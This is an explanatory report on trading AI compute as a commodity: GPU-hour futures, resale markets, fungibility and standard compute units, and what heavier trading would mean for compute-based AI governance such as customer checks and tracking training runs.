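# AI compute as a traded commodity and what it means for compute governance

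## How AI compute is bought and why governments watch it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first built to draw images and later found well suited to the arithmetic in neural networks. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, using a large body of data until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model for users. Rental companies sell compute by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Researchers and lawmakers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

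Since early 2025, startups and exchanges have set out to trade GPU-hours like oil or grain, with price indices, marketplaces and planned futures contracts. Governments have begun to use compute as a way to regulate AI, because whoever houses the chips can count them and cut off a user. Heavy trading in compute might make this kind of regulation harder or might not affect it, depending largely on what people are trading.

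### From the chip maker to the user

The AI chip supply chain begins with very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90% and TSMC's 2020 share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90%. These figures are now old, and the paper warns that this concentration could change.

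Data centres then house and power the chips. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, which Sastry and colleagues calculate would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A cloud company may own the data centre or lease space in it from a landlord. Hyperscalers are the few giant cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while neoclouds are smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. Brokers, marketplaces and customers with spare hours may resell what they have rented. The final users include AI developers, university laboratories and banks. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models.

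Most AI development happens on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. A renter acquires the right to send instructions to a chip over a network. That right can pass from a neocloud to a broker to a startup in an afternoon, while the chip stays in the same rack, with the same owner and electricity meter.

### Owning, reserving, renting and reselling

A developer that wants full control can buy its own chips, but it pays up front, may wait months for a large order, and bears the loss when newer chips make its own less valuable.

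The main alternative is a reservation, in which the customer commits to a block of capacity for months or years at a negotiated price. According to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil*, AI companies have so far relied on long advance purchases of this kind to secure both supply and price. With on-demand rental, the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, but risks finding no machines free. Cloud companies also sell interruptible capacity at a discount, which they can take back at short notice. This suits work that can save its progress and restart. They usually market it as "spot" capacity, using the word more narrowly than commodity traders do.

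Resale is the newest way to get compute. A firm that has reserved more than it needs can sell the surplus, and it has reason to sell quickly because unused GPU-hours can't be stored. On its sales page, *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), the startup Computable offered H100 machines by the calendar week through a sealed auction, with a standing offer to buy back whatever the customer did not use. Owners also sell used chips, which transfers the hardware itself as well as the use of it. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) reported that the marketplace Compute Exchange opened a venue for older Nvidia GPUs in July 2026.

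How much compute is sold by each route is largely unknown. Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance firm Caffrey.AI, told Kutler that sellers have no duty to report physical deals, so no public dataset exists. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets in the United States, has had to ask the industry for the numbers. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives its preliminary view that private bilateral agreements account for most of the economic value and tend to stay undisclosed. Posted hourly rates and resale platforms therefore probably reflect the smaller part of the market.

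### The vocabulary, with soybeans

Soybeans of one grade are fungible, meaning that buyers don't mind which farm they came from. The market for them is liquid if a buyer can quickly get a large quantity without pushing the price up much. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, if a village has only two soybean growers, their beans may be identical, but there is hardly any market for them.

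For crops to trade on exchanges, both the crops and the contracts had to be fungible, which took some work. In a 1982 ruling that the CFTC quotes, the US Supreme Court recounted how nineteenth-century exchanges wrote standard terms for a crop's quantity and grade, the time and place of delivery, and payment, leaving traders to settle only the price.

A spot purchase is for immediate delivery at today's price. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, on standard terms, through an exchange. For example, a farmer who expects to harvest 5,000 bushels of soybeans in the autumn might sell one futures contract to secure $10 a bushel. If soybeans sell for $9 in the autumn, the farmer gains $1 a bushel on the contract, which makes up for the lower price of the crop.

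Under physical delivery, the farmer hands the beans to the buyer and collects $50,000. Under cash settlement, the farmer sells the beans to a local mill for $45,000, and the buyer pays the farmer the difference of $1 a bushel, or $5,000. Either way, the farmer receives $50,000 and the buyer bears the fall in price.

Even when a contract calls for delivery, most traders close out their positions beforehand. In *Physical Delivery vs. Cash Settlement*, from the Chicago exchange company CME Group, a commentator with 30 years in the business cannot name one trader who took delivery of the 40,000 pounds of cattle in a live-cattle contract. Meat packers often take delivery because they want the cattle.

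### Trading the price and trading the capacity

The CFTC expects most compute futures to settle in cash at first, since delivering computing capacity through an exchange is awkward. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out a cash-settled contract on 730 GPU-hours, about one chip running for a month. Regulators have delayed its launch until at least early 2027, according to a Chinese press report, 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026).

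In an example with invented prices, a startup will need 1,000 H100s for a month next spring and fears that the rental rate, now $3 an hour, will rise. It buys 1,000 of these contracts at $3. By spring the rate is $4. The startup receives $730,000 from the contracts and pays its cloud company $730,000 more than it had budgeted, so its net cost is still $3 an hour. The two amounts match only because the startup's rent rose exactly as much as the index behind the contract. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* uses the term "basis risk" for the danger that the gap between the rent and the index widens or narrows unexpectedly.

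However, the exchange has not supplied any chips. If every cloud company has sold out, the startup receives money from whoever took the other side of the trade, perhaps a neocloud or a trading firm, but it still can't do its training run, because the trade has not changed which customers have the GPUs.

Now suppose the startup has reserved its 1,000 chips and finishes two weeks early. It sells the remaining 336,000 GPU-hours to a company its cloud provider has never dealt with. A different organisation is now running its own programs on those machines, even if no price index has moved. Jasper Zhang, the chief executive of Hyperbolic, made the commercial side of this point in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), arguing that a hedge against rising rents does nothing for a firm stuck with reservations it cannot use. The argument is sound, though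 Zhang has an interest in making it because Zhang is proposing a resale market.

Cash-settled futures transfer price risk, while resale changes who uses the chips, so a governance rule written for one will mostly not cover the other. A physically settled compute future would deliver capacity to somebody, so for governance it belongs with resale. Cash-settled futures could also slowly affect the physical market through finance. Kutler reported that Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW has invested in the company behind CME's index, told a CFTC advisory committee that such contracts would reduce the cost of capital. The CFTC has asked whether a listed contract would alter how providers allocate capacity among purchasers. If it did, futures would over some years affect who can afford to build and own clusters, but they would neither reveal nor conceal who is using a given cluster at a given time.

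### Why regulators look at compute

The usual case for regulating AI through compute was set out in a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group led from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge. They credit Hwang with raising the idea in 2018. They start from the premise that compute strongly affects what a model can do. The compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, a 350-million-fold increase. Developers kept paying for it because larger runs kept producing better models.

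Compute has to be more than important to be a practical lever for governance. Sastry and colleagues argue that four further properties set it apart from the other ingredients of AI.

- **Detectable.** A large cluster holds thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and sits in a building that can cost billions of dollars. The paper cites an estimate of only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.
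- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can shut others out, in the crudest case by unplugging it, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. Algorithms and data have no such plug once somebody has published them. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Cloud companies already record chip-hours in order to bill for them.
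- **Made by few suppliers.** A government that wants to influence the flow of advanced chips has only a few firms to deal with, and a newcomer would need years and billions of dollars to join them.

Resale affects these properties unevenly. Data centres are as visible as before and the number of chip makers doesn't change, but it is harder to know what happens inside them. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models its customers are training, and that a regulator would need the owner to monitor and report. The owner can report only what it knows. If the computing time has passed through two resellers, the owner can still cut off access but may not know who would lose it. Its usage records are accurate, but they cover only the computing time it sold itself.

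Compute was already becoming a less reliable means of governing AI, for reasons unrelated to markets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute. Extra compute at inference can make a model more capable after training, and distillation lets a developer train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run across many clusters that are each too small to attract monitoring. Resale could noticeably worsen only this last problem, by making capacity on those clusters easier to buy. Regulators who find AI development harder to follow in a few years should therefore not assume that trading is the only cause.

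### How much trade it would take

Trading compute as a commodity could affect three of its uses in governance: checking customers, tracking training runs, and limiting the concentration of control over AI. Whether each use would stop working or work differently depends on how much compute changes hands, how fast, and among how many parties. The amount of compute that would have to change hands differs enormously among the three uses.

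Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a seller to establish who a client is and who is behind it. The total volume of resale is a poor measure of whether these checks work, because a single unchecked resale to a buyer the operator would have refused can defeat them, while a million resales do no harm if every reseller checks as carefully as the operator did. More useful measures are the share of GPU-hours whose real user differs from the customer on the operator's books, the number of resellers between them, and whether a sale completes faster than a proper check can.

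In some places, legal duties begin when a training run exceeds a compute threshold, so tracking a run requires somebody to see its total size. A run of a million GPU-hours, finished in a month, needs about 1,370 chips working throughout. A single cloud company supplying all of them would see one large order, but if the developer split the purchase evenly among ten sellers, each would see an order for only 137 chips. This would hide the run's size only if the developer could get enough hours in time, the sellers did not share information about their orders, and the machines were linked well enough to train a single model. The last condition is demanding, and unused capacity scattered across other firms' reservations may well not meet it.

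Concentration would take far more trade to change than either of the other two, but here trade might help. Having few suppliers makes compute easy to regulate, but it also gives those suppliers considerable power, and Sastry and colleagues warn that careless compute governance could centralise power further. To reduce concentration, firms other than today's largest holders would have to gain and keep control of a sizeable share of all capacity. How quickly capacity changes hands matters little. A startup that rents chips week by week through a chain of intermediaries still depends on the hyperscaler that supplies them, however many trades it makes.

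## Deciding whether one GPU-hour can stand in for another

GPU-hours would be fungible, like soybeans of one grade, if buyers didn't mind which ones they got. The CFTC doubts that the market has reached this point. In its August 2026 request for comment, it lists limited standardisation and fungibility among the obstacles to a mature market and asks what the underlying commodity should be, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie, reports the doubt more softly, saying that compute "may not yet" have the uniformity that usually goes with derivatives.

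A buyer or exchange can test whether GPU-hours are interchangeable by listing the features buyers care about and measuring how much each one varies among GPU-hours sold under the same name. The standard unit has to specify any feature that varies enough to change the price a buyer would pay, and it can leave out the rest.

### What buyers care about

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) is a rating of GPU clouds for prospective renters, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It draws on interviews with more than 200 customers, sets out criteria in 10 categories and reviews 77 providers. The tests covered networking, storage, monitoring, support and security as well as the chips, and only 19 providers earned a medal. Such ratings are partly a matter of opinion, but prices also suggest that GPU-hours differ between providers. Nebius, one of two providers in the top tier, consistently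 charges more than its rivals. Customers probably wouldn't pay that premium if any GPU-hour would do, though *ClusterMAX 3.0* also describes a shortage of supply, so some of the premium may be for availability.

How much an attribute matters depends heavily on the size of the job.

| Attribute | Job on one eight-chip machine | Training run on thousands of chips | In a standard unit |
|---|---|---|---|
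| Chip model | Sets the speed | Sets the speed; mixed models are awkward | Fix |
| Memory | Decides whether an AI model fits | Decides how to split the AI model up | Fix |
| Chips connected together | Eight are enough | Needs thousands in one cluster | Fix |
| Network between machines | Hardly matters | Can decide the speed of the whole run | Fix for clusters |
| Location | Matters for quick replies and data laws | Matters for law and for moving large datasets | Name a region |
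| Start date | Often flexible | All chips must be free at once | Fix a window |
| Duration | Hours or days | Weeks or months without a break | Fix |
| Reliability | Failures are rare | Failures come daily | Set a minimum |
| Security | Depends on the data | A stolen model may be worth more than the run | Set a minimum |
| Software | The customer usually brings it | The customer and provider tune it together | Mostly leave open |

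Reliability matters more to customers who use more chips at once. CUDO Compute's *Why identical GPU clusters diverge in production* cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a customer with eight chips would wait almost nine months for an interruption. If a cloud's chips failed twice as often, the small customer would notice little difference, but the large one would have a serious problem.

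### How far machines of the same name differ

Chips of the same model leave the factory slightly different, and they slow down when they run hot or short of power. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Sinha and colleagues, which found that performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. In *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues at Meta and Harvard tested a much larger fleet of more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs from several generations. They timed matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in neural networks, and found a spread of 1.6% to 14% between chips, depending on the hardware and its surroundings. Repeating the same calculation 1,000 times on one typical chip gave a spread of 1% to 6.5%, so part of the variation is noise that would affect any buyer.

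The rest seems to be a lasting property of individual chips. *GEM* (2026) reports that in tests of three types of AI chip, the same units stayed slowest as the amount of work changed. This makes the problem easier for a market because an operator can test each chip once and grade it, though testing thousands still takes a lot of labour.

A customer with one machine can ignore a speed difference of a few percent. In a large training run, however, the chips work through each step together and wait for the slowest before starting the next. If one chip in a hundred is slow, an eight-chip job has about an 8% chance of including one, while a thousand-chip job will almost certainly include several. Golden and colleagues looked at a run on more than 64,000 GPUs in which the median step took 19.3 seconds, but one step in twenty took at least 12% longer (21.6 seconds or more). The network was partly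 responsible, with communication times varying almost three times as much as in a run on 16,000 GPUs.

The way a provider sets up its machines can matter as much as the chips. Nvidia compares its partners' clusters with its own reference design, and routinely finds that clusters of identical systems train 8% to 12% more slowly on the same job. The causes are mundane, such as a power-saving setting or a badly placed process. In one case, individual machines showed no problem, and a 31% gap appeared only when 512 GPUs worked together. In another, a configuration file missing from the customer's software environment reduced performance by 13% to 53%. Nvidia chose these two cases to teach debugging, so the 8% to 12% range is a better guide to what a buyer should expect.

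Engineers closed most of these gaps without replacing any hardware, but somebody renting for a week may not have the time or access to fix the provider's settings. Nvidia gives a quality label to clusters that reach 95% of its reference speed, and a market could use a label like this to grade training capacity. Nvidia would then be setting the standard for its own chips, which some buyers might not like.

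### Variety that comes from the customer

CUDO Compute also reports that two popular programs for running AI models differ in output by roughly 20% to 40% on identical hardware. This gap is not a reason to treat the GPU-hours as different, because customers can run the better program on any cloud.

GPU-hours that rent at the same price can differ widely in how heavily they use the hardware. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200s, varying the length of the text and the number of requests handled together. They recorded how heavily each of 321 workloads used the arithmetic units, the memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves to and from memory) and the links between chips. The machine would have rented at the same hourly rate for all 321. Memory bandwidth use differed by a factor of 45 between a heavy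 workload (the 95th percentile) and a light one (the 5th), and the factor was about 25 for arithmetic and 32 for the links.

Idle time explains some of this variation. The median workload lasting under a minute kept the machine busy 29% of the time, compared with 98% for workloads over ten minutes. The paper reports percentiles for this reason. The full range was about 200-fold, but the minimum on all three measures came from one 30-second job that worked for about two seconds.

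The 45-fold figure does not mean that one B200-hour is worth 45 times another, because the machine offered every workload the same resources. A mill and a tofu maker can likewise buy the same soybeans for different uses. But this variation among workloads complicates exchanging hours on one type of chip for hours on another. Among the 88 longest workloads, use of the arithmetic units had almost no correlation with use of memory bandwidth. A chip with faster memory and ordinary arithmetic would therefore be a valuable upgrade for some customers and no improvement for others.

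### The price of useful work

Engineers often describe a training job's efficiency by its utilisation, the share of the chip's theoretical top speed that the job achieves. Suppose a developer can rent H100s from one cloud at $2.00 an hour, where its job reaches 40% utilisation, or from another at $2.40, where it reaches 50%. Dividing price by utilisation gives the cost of an hour of full-speed work:

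- $2.00 ÷ 0.40 = $5.00
- $2.40 ÷ 0.50 = $4.80

For a job that needs 100,000 full-speed hours, the developer would rent 250,000 GPU-hours from the first cloud at $2.00 each, or 200,000 from the second at $2.40 each. The job would cost $500,000 on the first cloud and $480,000 on the second, so the second is 4% cheaper despite its higher hourly rate. The first cloud would have to cut its rate to $1.92 to match.

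SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reports that utilisation on an older type of Google Cloud H100 machine was 10% below average for one common kind of AI model and 15% to 20% below for another. SemiAnalysis concluded that customers should pay Google 10% to 20% less than the average rent. A commodity exchange would normally price a lower grade at a fixed discount. But here the right discount depends on what the buyer is training, so any single figure would overcharge one customer or undercharge another.

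Utilisation also matters to regulators who count FLOP. In the example, 250,000 GPU-hours at the first cloud and 200,000 at the second perform the same amount of arithmetic. Regulators can't work out the size of a training run from the hours rented unless they also know the chip and its utilisation.

A workable unit seems achievable for single machines. It could specify eight chips of a named model, in a named week and region, with a minimum tested speed and basic standards for uptime and security. Buyers of large clusters need so many more terms, covering the network, starting all the machines at once and handling failures, that they still have to negotiate a private contract. If this is right, capacity will trade freely in small lots first, and frontier developers will keep buying from providers that know their identity.

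### One contract per chip, or one unit for all chips

The simplest way to handle differences between chips is to trade each model separately. CME Group's planned futures do this, with one contract for the H100 and another for the B200. Nobody has to decide how many H100s equal a B200, and anyone can check which chip a rental involves. But this splits trading between contracts, and chips from less popular makers may never get one. Rentals of the same chip can also differ in networking and setup, which the model name doesn't show.

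A standard compute unit would combine trading in different chips by converting each chip into multiples of a reference chip. CME seems to have considered this. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the futures announced in May 2026 were to use a unit equal to one H100 running for an hour, with preset conversion factors for other chips. The specification CME published in August mentions no such conversion.

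Several of these units are weighted averages. The designer chooses a few attributes, divides a chip's value for each by the H100's, and averages the results using weights that add up to 1, so an H100 scores exactly 1. With hypothetical weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for memory, a chip with the H100's speed and twice its memory scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 units. A customer whose AI model already fitted on an H100 would pay for 1.3 units but get only as much work done as on an H100.

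Tests by the benchmarking organisation STAC show the same difficulty with real chips. At one cloud provider, a system with H100s processed batches of requests 2.1 times as fast as one with A100s, the previous generation, when running a small language model. With a larger model the ratio was 2.4. Suppose a contract set the conversion factor at 2.1, and a seller who owed 100 H100-hours delivered 210 A100-hours. A buyer running the larger model would need 240, so they would receive an eighth less than they needed. Sellers would learn to deliver whichever chip was most overvalued in the conversion table.

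Technical data sheets are not a reliable basis for the table either. Li and colleagues compared conversion factors from data sheets with factors calibrated on real performance. The two differed by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200, 74.2% for AMD's MI300X, and about 31% in the opposite direction for two Chinese chips. They take this as proof that a unit needs continual measurement. Their company is developing such a unit, and they concede that outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated values from data sheets, so some of the gap could come from the calibration. They also count at least five units already called "standard compute unit" or something similar.

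Even so, a rough conversion may be good enough for some purposes. A bank valuing a mixed fleet of chips as collateral can tolerate a 10% error that a buyer awaiting delivery would object to.

### Metering what the chips do

Another approach is to charge for work as it happens. McDougall and colleagues propose a bill with a fixed part for occupying the machine and a usage charge for each of the three resources they measured:

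bill = time × (a + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃)

Here *a* is a quarter of the normal hourly rate, each *u* is the average use of one resource as a share of its maximum, and each *b* is that resource's price. The provider sets the three prices so that, before any cap is applied, its existing customers would together pay what they pay now. The cap limits each bill to 150% of the flat charge. Light users save money and heavy users pay more. The chips' built-in counters already measure resource use about ten times a second.

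The scheme is fairer to light users, but providers may not want it. In a simulated market where the only new customers were those the flat rate had priced out, revenue fell by 1.8% in the median case and rose in only 32% of cases. Providers with a small share of their potential market usually gained, because lower bills brought in new customers. The paper predicts little interest from frontier labs, which negotiate their own deals.

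Metered use has a more basic weakness as a unit for trading, because neither the buyer nor the seller knows in advance how much of it a job will need. It also measures the work the hardware does, so a customer whose badly written program moves data back and forth needlessly pays more for the same result. The usage logs could still be useful for governance, since an operator would learn far more about a customer's job from them than from a count of hours.

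Li and colleagues meter the supply instead. They reduce a machine's capacity to account for heat, faults and competing work, and don't let an operator bill for more than the hardware could have delivered. Metering supply suits forward sales better because the seller can estimate capacity ahead of time, but so far their evidence comes from a trial with ten servers.

### Selling the output

Most users of AI buy tokens, not GPU time. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and they are usually priced per million. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, argues that tokens make a better commodity than chip time because customers care about the quality and speed of an answer, not which chip produced it. Financial firms are already moving in this direction. Silicon Data publishes a daily blended token price, the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, and the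 Hyperliquid Policy Center has asked the CFTC in a filing to allow contracts on token prices (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026).

Tokens are less uniform than they look. Xing acknowledges that prices for equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold between providers, which is hard to reconcile with fungibility. AI models also split text into tokens in different ways. In *The Graded Kilobyte*, Sarantinos (2026) therefore suggests charging by the kilobyte of output after compression with a standard public program. Anyone can check the measurement, and repetitive padding adds little to the charge because it compresses to almost nothing. An independent expert would grade the quality, using freshly generated test questions and hidden probes in about 0.05% of normal traffic.

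This separates quantity from quality neatly, but it depends almost entirely on the grader. Model makers would have a strong incentive to train their models for the grader's tests, and many valuable outputs, such as legal memos, can't be graded against a single right answer. Charging only for output also undercharges a customer who submits a hundred thousand tokens and wants one word back. Sarantinos answers that sellers would average such costs over all their customers, as insurers do.

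The difference between tokens and GPU-hours matters for governance because a token buyer gets answers from someone else's AI model and can't run a training program on the chips. The buyer could still use the answers to train a smaller model, but reselling tokens would not give an unknown customer control of a cluster.

### Auctions without a standard unit

Buyers and sellers could also skip the standard unit and let a computer match their detailed requirements. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan by the exchange builder OneChronos and Auctionomics, Nobel-winning auction economist Paul Milgrom's company. In their combinatorial auctions, participants would bid on packages and could list alternatives. A bidder might prefer B200s but accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money, or let others interrupt its work in exchange for a discount. AI agents would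 turn a plain-language request into a formal bid.

Suppose a provider has 32 B200s and 70 H100s free next week. A startup bids $27,000 for the B200s or $24,000 for the H100s, and wants only one of the two. A laboratory bids $29,000 for the B200s and has no use for the H100s. A single auction for both types gives the B200s to the laboratory and the H100s to the startup, and the winning bids total $53,000. If the provider ran a separate auction for each type, the startup would have to guess which one to enter and risk winning neither, or bid in both and risk winning both.

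Package bids suit large clusters especially well, because a developer can bid for 2,000 connected chips or none. But the auction produces prices for packages, which are hard to convert into the single price that a futures contract needs. Finding the best allocation also becomes much harder as the number of packages grows, and the method needs many bidders at the same time. In September 2025, the companies were hinting that a launch was imminent. Salmon quotes the OneChronos chief executive as saying that resale would reduce risk for buyers, and adds that every buyer would become a potential reseller. That would improve liquidity, but it would also multiply the number of firms that have to check customers.

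### What new chips do to an old unit

Soybeans will be much the same in three years, but Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every 18 to 24 months, by Xing's estimate. CME Group plans to list monthly contracts up to 36 months ahead, so the longest-dated contract would settle after Nvidia had released at least one new generation and perhaps two.

An H100 contract could still settle as long as enough people were renting H100s to set a price, but its users may have moved on to other chips. For example, a developer might buy H100 futures at $2.40 an hour to cover its needs in 2029, then find that it needs a newer chip. If H100 rents have halved to $1.20 by then and the newer chip's rent has held steady, the developer loses $876 on each 730-hour contract and saves nothing on the chip it rents.

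A standard compute unit can stay in use after its reference chip is replaced. Li and colleagues prove that changing the reference doesn't change any of the ratios between chips. If a new chip counts as 3 units and an A100 as 0.5, making the new chip the reference turns them into 1 and one sixth. The new chip is still worth six A100s, so old contracts only need to be rescaled. However, this doesn't help if the ratios go out of date. A new chip may be three times as fast as an older one on today's AI models and ten times as fast on a later design, and some later models may not fit into an A100's memory at all.

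The same problem is worse for model output. Xing puts the price of output from a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $1.50 two years later. A contract for output of that fixed quality would have lost over 97% of its value, and few customers would still have wanted the product by then. Sarantinos would redefine the quality grades as the best models improve, which keeps the contract relevant but changes what the buyer gets.

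Chip contracts can likewise specify one fixed chip or switch to newer chips over time. Owners of ageing H100s need a fixed contract, because it stays tied to the machines they own. Large sums depend on what such machines are worth. McDougall and colleagues cite a $500 billion financing package built on Nvidia's guarantee that old chips will keep some resale value. A developer that always rents the newest chips would want a contract that switches, and would have to trust whoever decides when to change the chip and at what ratio.

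## Measuring how easily GPU capacity can be bought and resold

A buyer who has chosen a chip and a contract still has to find a seller, and may later want to resell the capacity. Prices alone don't show how easy it will be to do either, and the difficulty may be quite different for eight chips than for eight thousand.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Volume traded | Ask marketplaces and brokers for completed GPU-hours, and divide by the GPU-hours available |
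| Independent buyers and sellers | Count the firms that own the machines, since several resellers may list the same one, and the firms behind the buyers' accounts |
| Gap between bid and offer | On one day, ask dealers what they would charge for a block and what they would pay for it |
| Largest order filled | Request quotes for 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 linked chips, and note where the offers stop |
| Time to fill | Record the days from the request until the chips are usable |
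| Price spread for one chip | Compare completed deals of the same length in the same week |
| Right to resell | Read the contract's clauses on transfer, subletting and early exit |

A regulator or a serious buyer could collect much of this data by asking a few dozen providers for quotes. Trading volume is harder to collect, because sellers don't have to report private deals.

Larger orders can cost more per chip, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose three sellers offer H100s for the next four weeks at different prices per chip-hour: 64 chips at $2.80, 64 at $3.00 and 128 at $3.50. A customer who wants 64 chips pays $2.80, while one who wants 256 has to buy all three lots and pays an average of $3.20, or 14% more. The lots are in different buildings, so a customer who needs linked chips for a training run can get at most 128.

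Suppose the highest bid is $2.50. Somebody who bought the first 64 chips and immediately resold them at that price would lose 30 cents on each of 43,008 GPU-hours, or about $12,900. If the gap between the buying and selling prices is wide, few customers will reserve capacity expecting to resell it.

A count of sellers can also overstate how much choice buyers have. If one of ten sellers has 55% of the business and the others have 5% each, buyers have much less choice than they would with ten equal sellers. Economists often adjust for this by squaring each seller's share (as a fraction), adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Here the result is about 3.1, so the market is roughly as competitive as one with three equal sellers.

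### H100 prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history for the H100. The contract price ranges below cover the middle 50% of prices in its survey. The composite index combines survey results with prices collected from clouds and marketplaces. The last column divides the width of each contract range by its midpoint.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | Width of contract range |
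|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 | 22% |
| Spring 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | 13% |
| Late 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | 10% |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | 29% |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | 27% |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | 30% |
| April 2026 | no figure | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | 25% |

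Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Memory prices also jumped, which made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

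These figures don't suggest that H100 rental is turning into a commodity, since prices for the same chip and contract length should then be converging. They did converge until late 2024, but the range has since become wider than it was in 2023. The midpoint was also $2.35 in spring 2024, when the range was less than half as wide. Ageing machines in varying condition, or a change in who answers the survey, may explain some of the widening.

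By mid-October 2026, neoclouds were completing H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents for newer chips then fell. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites an index of completed deals from the startup Ornn. By late November, the index showed rents for Nvidia's B300 down 24% since mid-October, with the H200 down 16% and the B200 down about 9% since early October. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) relays reports that multi-year contract prices had fallen considerably, but also that three index providers, including Ornn, showed rents holding fairly steady.

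The choice of starting date explains some of this disagreement. Parekh also reports that B200 rents had risen 48% since late August, so a 9% fall would leave them well above their summer level. The figures for different chips are harder to reconcile. Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 for the H200, more than double the October rate for the H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so this gap seems too large, and the two prices are probably for different kinds of deal.

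### Order size and waiting time

In March 2026, even a small order was hard to fill. SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers had sold out. Customers who wanted new Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, had to wait until June or July. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single eight-chip machines.

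Small orders had become much easier to fill by December, but large ones may not have. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Elon Musk's view that clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs are getting cheaper if they don't need high-speed networking. Musk said customers wanting at least 1,024 chips with fast links could not get enough even at a premium. This fits the earlier finding that large clusters are a different product from single machines. However, Musk's company SpaceX rents out large clusters and gains if customers think they are scarce. According to Parekh, SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at the same time, at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Any shortage of large clusters may therefore be limited to newer chips.

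In November, The Information also reported both a shortage and a surplus of GPU capacity. *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described startups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it. They were struggling to find enough, and some had begun to buy chips. Later that month, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. The market may have turned between the two reports. But the shortage and surplus seem likely to have overlapped, in which case capacity was not moving easily from firms that had too much to firms that had too little.

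GPU capacity has many sellers, including the 77 providers that Nanos and colleagues reviewed, but far fewer large buyers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic alone provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A provider that loses a buyer of that size has few possible replacements.

### How a trade happens

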